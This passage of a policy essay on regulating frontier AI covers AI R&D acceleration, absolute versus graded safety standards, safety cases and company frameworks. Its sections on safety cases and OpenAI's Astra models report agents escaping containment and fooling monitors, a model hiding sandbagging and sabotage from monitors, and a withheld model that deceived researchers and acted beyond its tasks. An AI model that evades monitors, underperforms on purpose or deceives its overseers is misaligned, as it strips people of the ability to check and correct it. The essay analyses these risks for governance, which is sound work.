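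A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with unusual access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The public cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

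How far AI can accelerate research depends partly on whether it gets better at judgement as well as at tasks a computer can mark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next is more like these tasks than like fixing a bug, so this weakness could hold back full automation for some time, though it has not prevented the acceleration that METR measured.

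Testing whether a model can accelerate research is also expensive. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an evaluation that used about $100,000 of model time to test seven frontier models on 36 long AI-research tasks. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model, but an agency would have to repeat the evaluation with each release and keep developing harder tasks.

### A faster method and a broken code

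AI also contributes to research in other fields. OpenAI has announced new results on long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including some in cryptography. Two hypothetical cases show why the fifth test is hard to apply to discoveries like these.

Suppose a model finds a faster method for a famous problem in computing. For a list of *n* numbers, the old method takes about *n*² steps and the new one about *n*^1.999. Experts had assumed that nobody could lower the exponent.

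This would be a major theoretical advance, but it would pose no threat to anyone. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent alone would reduce the number of steps by about 2%.

Suppose a model finds a mathematical weakness in the encryption that protects banks and government networks. Anyone who knew of the weakness could read secret messages until the networks' owners replaced the encryption, which might take years.

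On any ordinary reading, a model that could do this would fail the fifth test. The test concerns what a system can do, so the model would fail even if its developer had made everyone safer by reporting the weakness privately. A hostile owner of the same model could keep the weakness secret and use it. A stronger objection is that a single discovery does not by itself count as accelerating research. It would count if people would otherwise have needed years to make it, which an agency might think likely but could not prove.

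### Can "sufficiently" have a number?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a numerical threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic will treat progress as dramatically accelerated once it observes or expects capabilities advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that the increase is plausibly due to AI. In a securities filing in early November, the company stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on METR's assessment, read the assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

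METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes figures on both sides of 2, so neither side could prove whether progress had doubled. The outcome would therefore depend on whether the agency or the developer bore the burden of proof. The condition about causes could also be disputed. If progress had exactly doubled and AI was responsible for 60% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.6 times the old one, and a lawyer could argue that this falls short of the threshold.

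The number is still useful because it can be tied to a harm. If AI progress doubles in speed, people have half as long to prepare for new abilities. The model bill gave its agency 30 months to write the deployment requirements for the top tier. At double the earlier pace, AI would advance as much in those 30 months as it previously would have in five years.

A similar number would not work for science as a whole. Doubling the pace of crop research would threaten no country, but finding one weakness in widely used encryption could affect national security even if the average pace of science stayed the same. Ranking advances by scientific importance would not help either, because the faster crop research might well rank above the encryption weakness. For science other than AI research, the agency would do better to name the fields of concern, such as cryptography and the biology of pathogens,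 and describe the harmful result in each.

### The case for treating AI research separately

Faster AI research can produce better AI, which speeds up the research again. Most other sciences lack this loop, or have a much slower one. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz also reports that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people, less than a year away. The extrapolation may well be wrong, given the weaknesses in judgement. If it is right, a system that passes the other tests in one month could lead to a successor that fails them all soon afterwards.

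Regulators can also observe frontier AI research more easily than AI-assisted chemistry or medicine. A handful of companies do most frontier AI research, on computers that keep records, while AI-assisted chemistry and medicine are spread over thousands of laboratories. Progress in those fields also depends on physical experiments and, for drugs, on trials in patients. These slow the research however much AI contributes, and they give governments other places to intervene.

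A rule against accelerating other science would sacrifice a great deal, because curing diseases faster is one of the main reasons to build these systems. A limit on automated AI research would sacrifice less in the short run, but it would still have drawbacks. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous agents. Developers also cannot separate the abilities inside a model. Skill at mathematics and programming helps with both AI research and cryptography, so a system unable to do one would probably have to be unable to do the other. The reasons for treating AI research differently therefore support separate rules about what companies do with their systems, but developers are unlikely to be able to build a system that speeds up medicine and is inherently unable to speed up AI research.

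Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has proposed rules of this kind in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which lists automated AI research as a separate risk, alongside weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Developers would report confidentially to the government every quarter on how far they had automated their research and how people were overseeing it, and would report any material change within four business days. ARI wants short deadlines because it considers this ability the most likely to outpace any fixed schedule for reviewing standards. The plan also counts a company's internal use of a model as deployment, so a developer could not avoid the rules by keeping its best research model to itself. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, covered the plan in October, when a federal task force was working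 out the government's relationship with AI developers.

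## Graded standards in place of absolute ones

Inherent inability and proof of alignment are both absolute standards, because a system fails if it has any trace of the ability or if the proof has any gap. A graded standard permits some risk and specifies how much. The United States set an absolute standard for cancer-causing substances in food, and Congress abandoned part of it after 38 years.

### The Delaney Clause

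In 1958 Congress required companies to show that a food additive was safe before they sold it. James Delaney, a congressman from New York, secured a stricter rule for additives that cause cancer. Under the Delaney Clause, no additive "shall be deemed to be safe if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals. The clause set no minimum dose and did not let regulators weigh an additive's benefits against its risks. This seemed workable when scientists knew of few substances that caused cancer and chemists could rarely measure residues far below one part per million.

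Instruments then improved until chemists could detect substances at parts per billion and later parts per trillion. Laboratories also tested many more chemicals by feeding animals very large doses. Foods that had seemed free of carcinogens turned out to contain traces of them. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban saccharin, the only artificial sweetener then on the American market, because rats fed huge amounts had developed bladder tumours. Congress blocked the ban within months, and researchers later concluded that the tumours came from a process that does not occur in people.

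Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks. The FDA approved two dyes after estimating that the lifetime risk of cancer was at most 1 in 9 million from one and 1 in 19 billion from the other. A federal appeals court overturned the approvals in 1987 because the law made no exception for small risks. In 1992 another court rejected a similar exception that the Environmental Protection Agency had made for pesticides.

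The clause worked worst for pesticides. Regulators could weigh risks and benefits for residues on raw crops, but the clause applied if processing concentrated the residue, so the same chemical could be legal on a tomato and illegal in tomato paste. In 1987 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, described a "Delaney paradox" in which the clause could keep out a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers kept using an older, more dangerous one.

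In 1996, the Food Quality Protection Act removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause. It instead requires "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's combined exposure, with an extra safety margin for children. For cancer, regulators generally take this to mean a lifetime risk of about one in a million. The clause still covers other additives. In January 2025, the FDA used it to withdraw approval for the dye Red No. 3, while stating that the way the dye causes cancer in male rats does not occur in humans.

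An agency that applied "inherently unable" literally would have the same trouble with elicitation that regulators had with chemical detection. Each improvement in prompting or tools would reveal some dangerous ability in models that had seemed to lack it. The AI rule would also be stricter than the Delaney Clause, which at least required someone to find that a substance caused cancer. If the agency tested only new systems, customers might keep using an older model with poor safeguards while the agency reviewed a better-protected one.

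The limit on risk from AI should be very low, but not zero, because no developer could show that a capable system poses no risk. Defenders of absolute rules can point out that a mistake in the limit would be harder to correct for AI than for carcinogens, since a pandemic might kill millions before anyone could change the rule. A cancer risk of one in a million, spread over 340 million Americans, means about 340 extra cases over their lifetimes. Regulators can count those cases and tighten the limit.

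### A tolerable probability of a stated harm

A risk threshold is the highest probability of a particular harm that a regulator will accept. Aviation authorities, for example, expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To set a threshold for AI, the agency would choose a harm, such as an attack that kills a thousand people, and a limit, such as 1 in 10,000 per year. The developer would then estimate how much its system adds to the risk:

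extra risk per year = groups that try × chance of success without the model × (uplift − 1) × share of help that gets past the safeguards

Uplift, as in the discussion of weapons, is the chance of success with the model divided by the chance without it. Suppose 10 groups try each year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model, and the safeguards stop 95% of the dangerous help. The limit then allows an uplift of up to 3. If 100 groups try, the maximum falls to 1.2.

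Nobody knows the number of terrorist groups to within a factor of ten. The laboratory trial with novices gave a range for uplift of 0.69 to 2.35, which is entirely below 3 but falls on both sides of 1.2. So even with a good experiment, the answer could depend on a guess about the number of groups.

Leonie Koessler and colleagues, who proposed risk thresholds for frontier AI in 2024, recognised this problem. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds, which are easier to test. In the example, the agency would do the calculation once, choose an uplift of perhaps 1.5, and test each model against that. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds. This seems right, since most of the people who would bear the risk are not the company's customers.

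### A safety case for the frontier agent

A developer can also argue that a particular system is safe for a particular use. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. Operators now have to write a safety case, in which they identify what could go wrong and argue from evidence that they have controlled it. Marie Buhl and colleagues adapted the idea to frontier AI in 2024, dividing a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

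The arguments can rest on any of the four grounds that Joshua Clymer and colleagues listed in *Safety Cases*. An inability argument is that the system could not cause the harm even if nothing restrained it. A control argument is that containment and monitoring would prevent the harm. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but would not. A deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible, and is mainly for systems too advanced for people to assess. Inability is the simplest ground, but developers can no longer use it once their systems improve enough to cause the harm.

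The earlier comparison included a frontier agent that writes code and runs it on machines connected to the internet. A case for that agent might start by covering only one version, sold to identified companies for programming, for six months. The objective might be to keep the chance of even one escape from the agent's working environment below one in ten per month, and the case might also set limits for other harms.

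| Danger | Ground | Evidence | What would undermine the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a novice make a known weapon | Inability | The developer filtered the training data, and outside teams could not restore the knowledge within a stated budget | A customer supplies the missing papers |
| Escapes to outside computers | Control | The agent works in isolation, a monitor checks its actions, and specialists have attacked both | A flaw that nobody has found |
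| Tries to escape in the first place | Trustworthiness | The agent made no attempt in 500 realistic tests | The agent recognised the tests |

Combining the last two rows gives an estimate of how many escapes would go unnoticed each month. By the earlier formula for repeated failures, 500 tests without an escape attempt show with 95% confidence that the agent tries to escape in at most 0.6% of tasks. If customers give it a million tasks a month, that could be as many as 6,000 attempts. Suppose the isolation holds against 999 attempts in 1,000, and the monitor catches 99 in 100. If these defences fail independently, the developer should expect at most 0.06 unnoticed escapes a month, which meets the objective. But an agent skilled enough to break the isolation may also be skilled enough to fool the monitor. If the monitor misses every attempt that breaks the isolation, the upper limit rises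 to 6 a month.

An assessor would therefore spend most of the time checking whether the defences could fail together. The inability test would have ended much sooner, because the agent can copy itself, which is enough to fail. The safety case takes more work and judgement, but it lets the assessor distinguish a well-contained agent from one with an open internet connection.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI company with a product ready to launch has at least as strong an incentive to assume its system is safe.

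### Waiting for scientific consensus

The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, published in October 2025, proposes a ban on AI that significantly outperforms all people at essentially every mental task. Lifting the ban would require "broad scientific consensus" and public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, were among the first to sign.

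Consensus is a graded standard because scientists can agree that something is safe enough without a proof. It also takes the judgement away from the developer. But the statement does not define "broad" consensus. For example, an agency could ask whether nine in ten members of an independent panel estimate that the yearly chance of losing control of the system is below a set limit.

Researchers were far from consensus by any such measure when they last answered a large survey on the subject. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them thought there was at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

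Choosing the panel would be hard because many of the best-informed researchers work for the companies that want permission, so the agency would have to either lose much of their knowledge or give the companies a vote. Consensus also forms slowly and about general methods, so it suits a decision to lift a ban on a whole class of systems better than a decision about a single model, for which the agency would still need something like a safety case.

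### Top tiers that companies wrote for themselves

The leading AI companies have published frameworks that set out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and how they would respond. These frameworks are the closest thing to a trial of the model bill's top tier, and the companies had to specify what section 9 leaves undefined.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls its highest level "Critical". A model reaches it by any of these routes:

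- In biology and chemistry, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without people.
- In cybersecurity, it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.
- In self-improvement, it works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months.

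These definitions are far more specific than "extremely high-concern", though "many" and "hardened" leave room for argument. They also set a very high bar for harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. SB 1047's threshold for cyberattacks was $500 million in damage, at least 400 times lower. For self-improvement, OpenAI's Critical level requires progress at five times the 2024 pace, while Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration (described in the previous section) is twice an earlier pace.

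OpenAI tracks only risks it can measure, so a danger with no good test does not trigger any threshold. Models at the "High" level need adequate safeguards before release, and models at the higher "Critical" level also need them during development. Until OpenAI has specified what would meet a Critical standard, its framework requires it to "halt further development".

This was looser than OpenAI's previous policy, which ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). The new version lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

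Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its first policy, in 2023, put off defining the fourth level and above, much as the model bill put off defining its top tier, but Anthropic promised to write the definition before it trained models at the third. It also promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause even if other companies did not, arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits it to publishing regular risk reports.

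Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. Since September 2025, its framework has called for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one. In the terms used earlier, the capability level is the entry test and the safety case is the clearance test. A model can therefore leave the tier without losing the ability that put it there, which avoids the main oddity of the five tests.

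The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets a common procedure for companies that sign its safety chapter. They define tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error, and may proceed only if it is. Companies still choose their own criteria, but they must submit them in writing to a regulator, which can challenge them.

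### OpenAI reaches its own top tier

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical in any category, and it received that rating for an ability that does not appear in the five tests.

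OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 that became known more recently, and it did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and developed working attacks from them.

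Tests by other organisations gave broadly consistent results. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the success rate on its hard challenges with real software and hardware rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra. Neither model solved a challenge in the most difficult group, so a sceptic could argue that Astra fell short of the threshold of "many" hardened systems. However, OpenAI had little commercial reason to rate its own model too high.

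Stronger evidence came in December from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, and that Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. That implies a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. AISI judged that the result supported the Critical rating for both models. It had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start, so the test measures the models' ability rather than the danger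 of the product on sale.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its framework. The two-week training pause after the Hugging Face attack had already covered some of Astra's training, although Astra took no part in the attack. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on 7 August the company paused activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, while other work continued. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, four days before OpenAI confirmed the rating.

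On a strict reading, "halt further development" meant stopping all work on Astra until OpenAI had specified its Critical safeguards. OpenAI could reply that the halt applied only once a model had reached the Critical level, and that it had specified the safeguards by 1 September. The framework does not state whether "cannot rule out" is enough to trigger the halt. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described such a revision as future work, and two weeks later OpenAI rated Astra by the 2025 definition.

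OpenAI's safeguards were substantial. It isolated its research systems more strictly and had automatic monitors check everything Astra did with tools. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. At launch, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities. By November, OpenAI was offering a specialised model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, and expanding access for trusted defenders.

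OpenAI therefore based its case for release on both control and trustworthiness. In a test of attempts to bypass the models' refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and Sol refused 59%. In simulations that gave the models a hard task and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

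But OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Its *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes sabotage. One of the two grounds for release had therefore become stronger and the other weaker. An outsider cannot tell whether the combination was sufficient, because OpenAI had never stated what probability of severe harm it would accept. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already complained that the 2025 text "isn't much of a commitment" without a required level of assurance.

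In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it would withhold its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to reports summarised in Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI gave up a launch it had planned for the following month, so it was applying a real standard, even if nobody outside the company knows exactly what that standard is.

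### When the developer sets the bar and judges itself

The most serious objection to graded standards is that the developer decides what counts as safe enough, decides whether its own model qualifies, and can change the standard when a model gets close to it. An absolute rule leaves the developer much less discretion. Critics can find plenty of evidence in the developers' frameworks. OpenAI loosened its release rule in 2025, before it had any model at the Critical level. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It also reworded its upper weapons threshold, making it harder to reach.

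A company can revise its thresholds without trying to evade them. Early thresholds were guesses, and a company that learns that a test measures the wrong thing should replace it. Congress also had good reason to change its standard for pesticides, but it did so by passing a public law, and it had no financial stake in pesticide sales, whereas an AI company that revises its own thresholds is setting the standard for products it sells.

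Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI broke this law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with the Act. The framework commits the company to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. By mid-September, OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

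OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It also said that its Preparedness Framework, which it had used to assess both models, remained the basis of its approach. But the framework has no category for loss of control, the risk that mattered most after the summer's escapes. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which would not deter a company of OpenAI's size. The law also lets companies choose the rules they must follow, so a company can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less.

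Outside verification answers part of the objection. On 28 September, 25 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, AISI reported that in its simulations the model carried out unauthorised attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both findings can be true, since the tests put the models in different situations, but a regulator with only the company's results would have formed too favourable a view. However, AISI's report came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

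Verifiers also need access and independence. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research depended on internal evidence that the public cannot see. Haddon-Cave criticised the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case for approving poor work. Several current bills would use outside verifiers, and how well this works will depend heavily on who pays them and whether they can delay a release. A verifier can only check a model against a standard, so someone other than the developer has to set at least part of that standard.

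A graded standard can include a fixed minimum level of safety that operators cannot negotiate. British safety regulators, for example, divide risks into three bands. For members of the public, they generally treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 from an industrial activity as intolerable, whatever its benefits, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which leaves room for judgement and negotiation.

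For the top tier, the law could specify which harms count, the highest acceptable probability of each, and the point at which development must stop. It could also prohibit companies from loosening safeguards in response to a competitor's release. Companies would still write their own safety cases and could adopt stricter rules than the law required.

A fixed limit can turn out to be wrong, as the Delaney Clause did, so the agency would need the power to revise it publicly. Companies should be able to revise their own frameworks too, but the law could apply a looser version only to models whose training begins after the change. Under such a law, OpenAI could have relaxed its rules for Astra's successors but not for Astra.

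## Specifying the tier before any system reaches it

OpenAI published its definition of the Critical level almost 16 months before it first suspected that a model had reached it, so outsiders could compare the company's conduct with that definition. A legislature that wants to define a similar tier in law must choose what to measure and who may complete or change the definition as AI advances. American officials have already restricted models without any legal definition. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would give the government clearer power to do so.

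### Five possible triggers

A trigger is the measurement that brings a system into the tier. Legislators have mostly considered five:

| Trigger | What it measures | When the developer knows it | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The computing that went into the model | Before training | Use more efficient methods, or train on a stronger model's outputs |
| Developer spending | The size of the company | Before training | Keep revenue low, or move work outside the corporate group |
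| Benchmark scores | Performance on a fixed set of tasks | During training | Train the model to do badly on those tasks |
| Capability thresholds | Ability to cause a stated harm | After thorough testing | Test with little effort |
| Likeness to an earlier model | Distance from a model the regulator already knows | After training | Pick a convenient comparison, or advance in small steps |

The triggers that a developer knows earliest are the least informative about danger. Developers know compute and spending before training starts, but these measure only the resources that go into a model. A capability threshold measures what the model can do, and nobody can apply it until there is a model to test.

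Compute also becomes a worse guide every year. Suppose an ability takes 10^26 operations to train today, and better methods cut that requirement threefold a year. After *t* years the requirement is

10^26 ÷ 3^*t*

This reaches 10^24 when 3^*t* = 100, which takes about 4.2 years. A model trained with a hundredth of the legal limit would then match the model legislators had in mind when they wrote the limit. The rate is realistic, since Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year.

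An agency could keep up with efficiency gains by lowering the line, but the leading bill of the summer would not have allowed this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, drew the line at 10^26 operations and let a new Under Secretary of Commerce "increase" it after reviewing it at least every two years, taking efficiency gains into account. Those gains would justify a lower number. At the assumed rate, the compute needed for the same ability would fall ninefold in two years, to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The sponsors presumably wanted to protect small companies. They could also argue that the first model with a new ability will probably still be above the line, and that once the ability takes little compute, there will be too many developers to supervise. These are fair reasons to set a high line, but they do not justify forbidding the official to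 lower it if the first dangerous model turns out to be a small one.

The July text closed one gap by counting the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. It did not count the computing a model uses while working on an answer, which can also improve the answer.

A developer's obligations would depend on its revenue and AI spending. Rep. Trahan's office explains that every developer of a frontier model would publish a report on it before or at release, and would tell the government about critical safety incidents, such as stolen weights or loss of control. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need continuing assessment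 by an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government.

A company's accounts are hard to falsify, and the bill counted affiliates, so a developer could not avoid the thresholds by splitting itself up. But a developer had to pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would have had to file only the incident reports, plus the public report if it released a model. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars while planning to sell no product before superintelligence. The bill also counted money spent on security and evaluation, so a company that tested its models more would reach the next tier slightly sooner.

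Benchmarks stop being useful once models score close to 100%. The most workable arrangement uses an easily measured trigger to select systems for testing and a capability threshold to decide which of them enter the top tier. The trigger can be set low because a false alarm means a round of tests for the developer rather than a licence application.

### Limits measured by perplexity

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,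 suggested perplexity as the measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word at a time and gives each next word a probability. If the words that actually came next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model assigns three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

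Perplexity has advantages as a trigger because it costs little to measure, developers can follow it throughout training, and it improves smoothly. In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the prediction error of language models falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow, so a developer can forecast the result of a training run before paying for it. A perplexity limit also accounts for gains in efficiency. A company that reaches the same perplexity with a third of the compute would still reach the limit, whereas it would fall below a limit on compute.

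Kaplan, now at Anthropic, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The reply included Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The last point is the most serious. Models first learn to predict text. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for completing tasks, which can make a model that was mediocre at programming excellent at it without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity even if only one could break into a company's network. A developer at the limit would naturally put its computing power into this second stage, the kind of training that Bengio and colleagues want to keep out of their predictor.

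A developer could also game the measurement easily, because it would want a bad score. It could train the model without the kind of text used in the measurement, or take the measurement after further training had disturbed the model's predictions. A regulator could make this harder by keeping the test passages secret and measuring the model before reinforcement learning.

Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next word than even small language models of the time, which could do almost no useful work alone. If a perplexity limit were set at human performance, models would have crossed it years ago. An agency would have to tie each limit to a known model, for example by requiring new safeguards when a developer's model has a perplexity a set amount below that of the best model already tested. Perplexity could then replace compute as the easily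 measured first trigger, but the agency would still have to test what a model can do.

### Who completes the definition

The legislature can write the whole definition itself. Developers then know whether it covers them, and nobody can weaken it without a public vote. But small changes in wording matter a lot, and legislators make them quickly. In June 2026 sponsors released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk, unlike those in state laws, did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, added the requirement in July. Under the July wording, a model that helped with ten attacks that killed ten people each would not present a catastrophic risk, even though it contributed to 100 deaths.

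Some states have largely avoided specifying the tier themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after the veto of SB 1047, bills in California, New York and Michigan shifted from liability towards transparency. The bills required large developers to publish their own safety protocols. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this approach. The approach leaves the most important definitions to the companies, with the drawbacks discussed in the previous section.

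A second possibility is to have an agency define the tier by a deadline. The model bill allowed 12 months for the definition and 30 for the deployment requirements, while the July FRONTIER Act gave the Under Secretary only 180 days to write three sets of rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the Act creates this official's office in a single line among its definitions. Staffing matters as much as legal authority. One federal blueprint would have relied on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

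Agencies can also miss deadlines by decades. In 1990 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration to settle the status of high-risk medical devices that had not gone through full review because they were of a type sold before 1976. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that 20 types were still not going through it. Congress got a better result with hazardous waste, where a 1984 law would automatically ban burying untreated waste unless the Environmental Protection Agency set treatment standards by certain dates. The agency signed the last main set in May 1990, the month of the final deadline. The model bill had no such fallback, but it could have included a provisional definition that took effect if the agency produced none within 12 months.

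U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed gathering evidence before defining the tier. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would set up a testing programme to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights". MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains that the Department of Energy would have 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system, which could include licensing or a new agency. Congress would then use the test results to write the definition, but this would require a second law, which it would not be obliged to pass.

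The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission designate individual general-purpose models as having systemic risk. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. It considers the model's size, data and compute, its benchmark results, its autonomy and tools, and its reach, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses in the Union use the model. Once six months have passed since a designation, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider.

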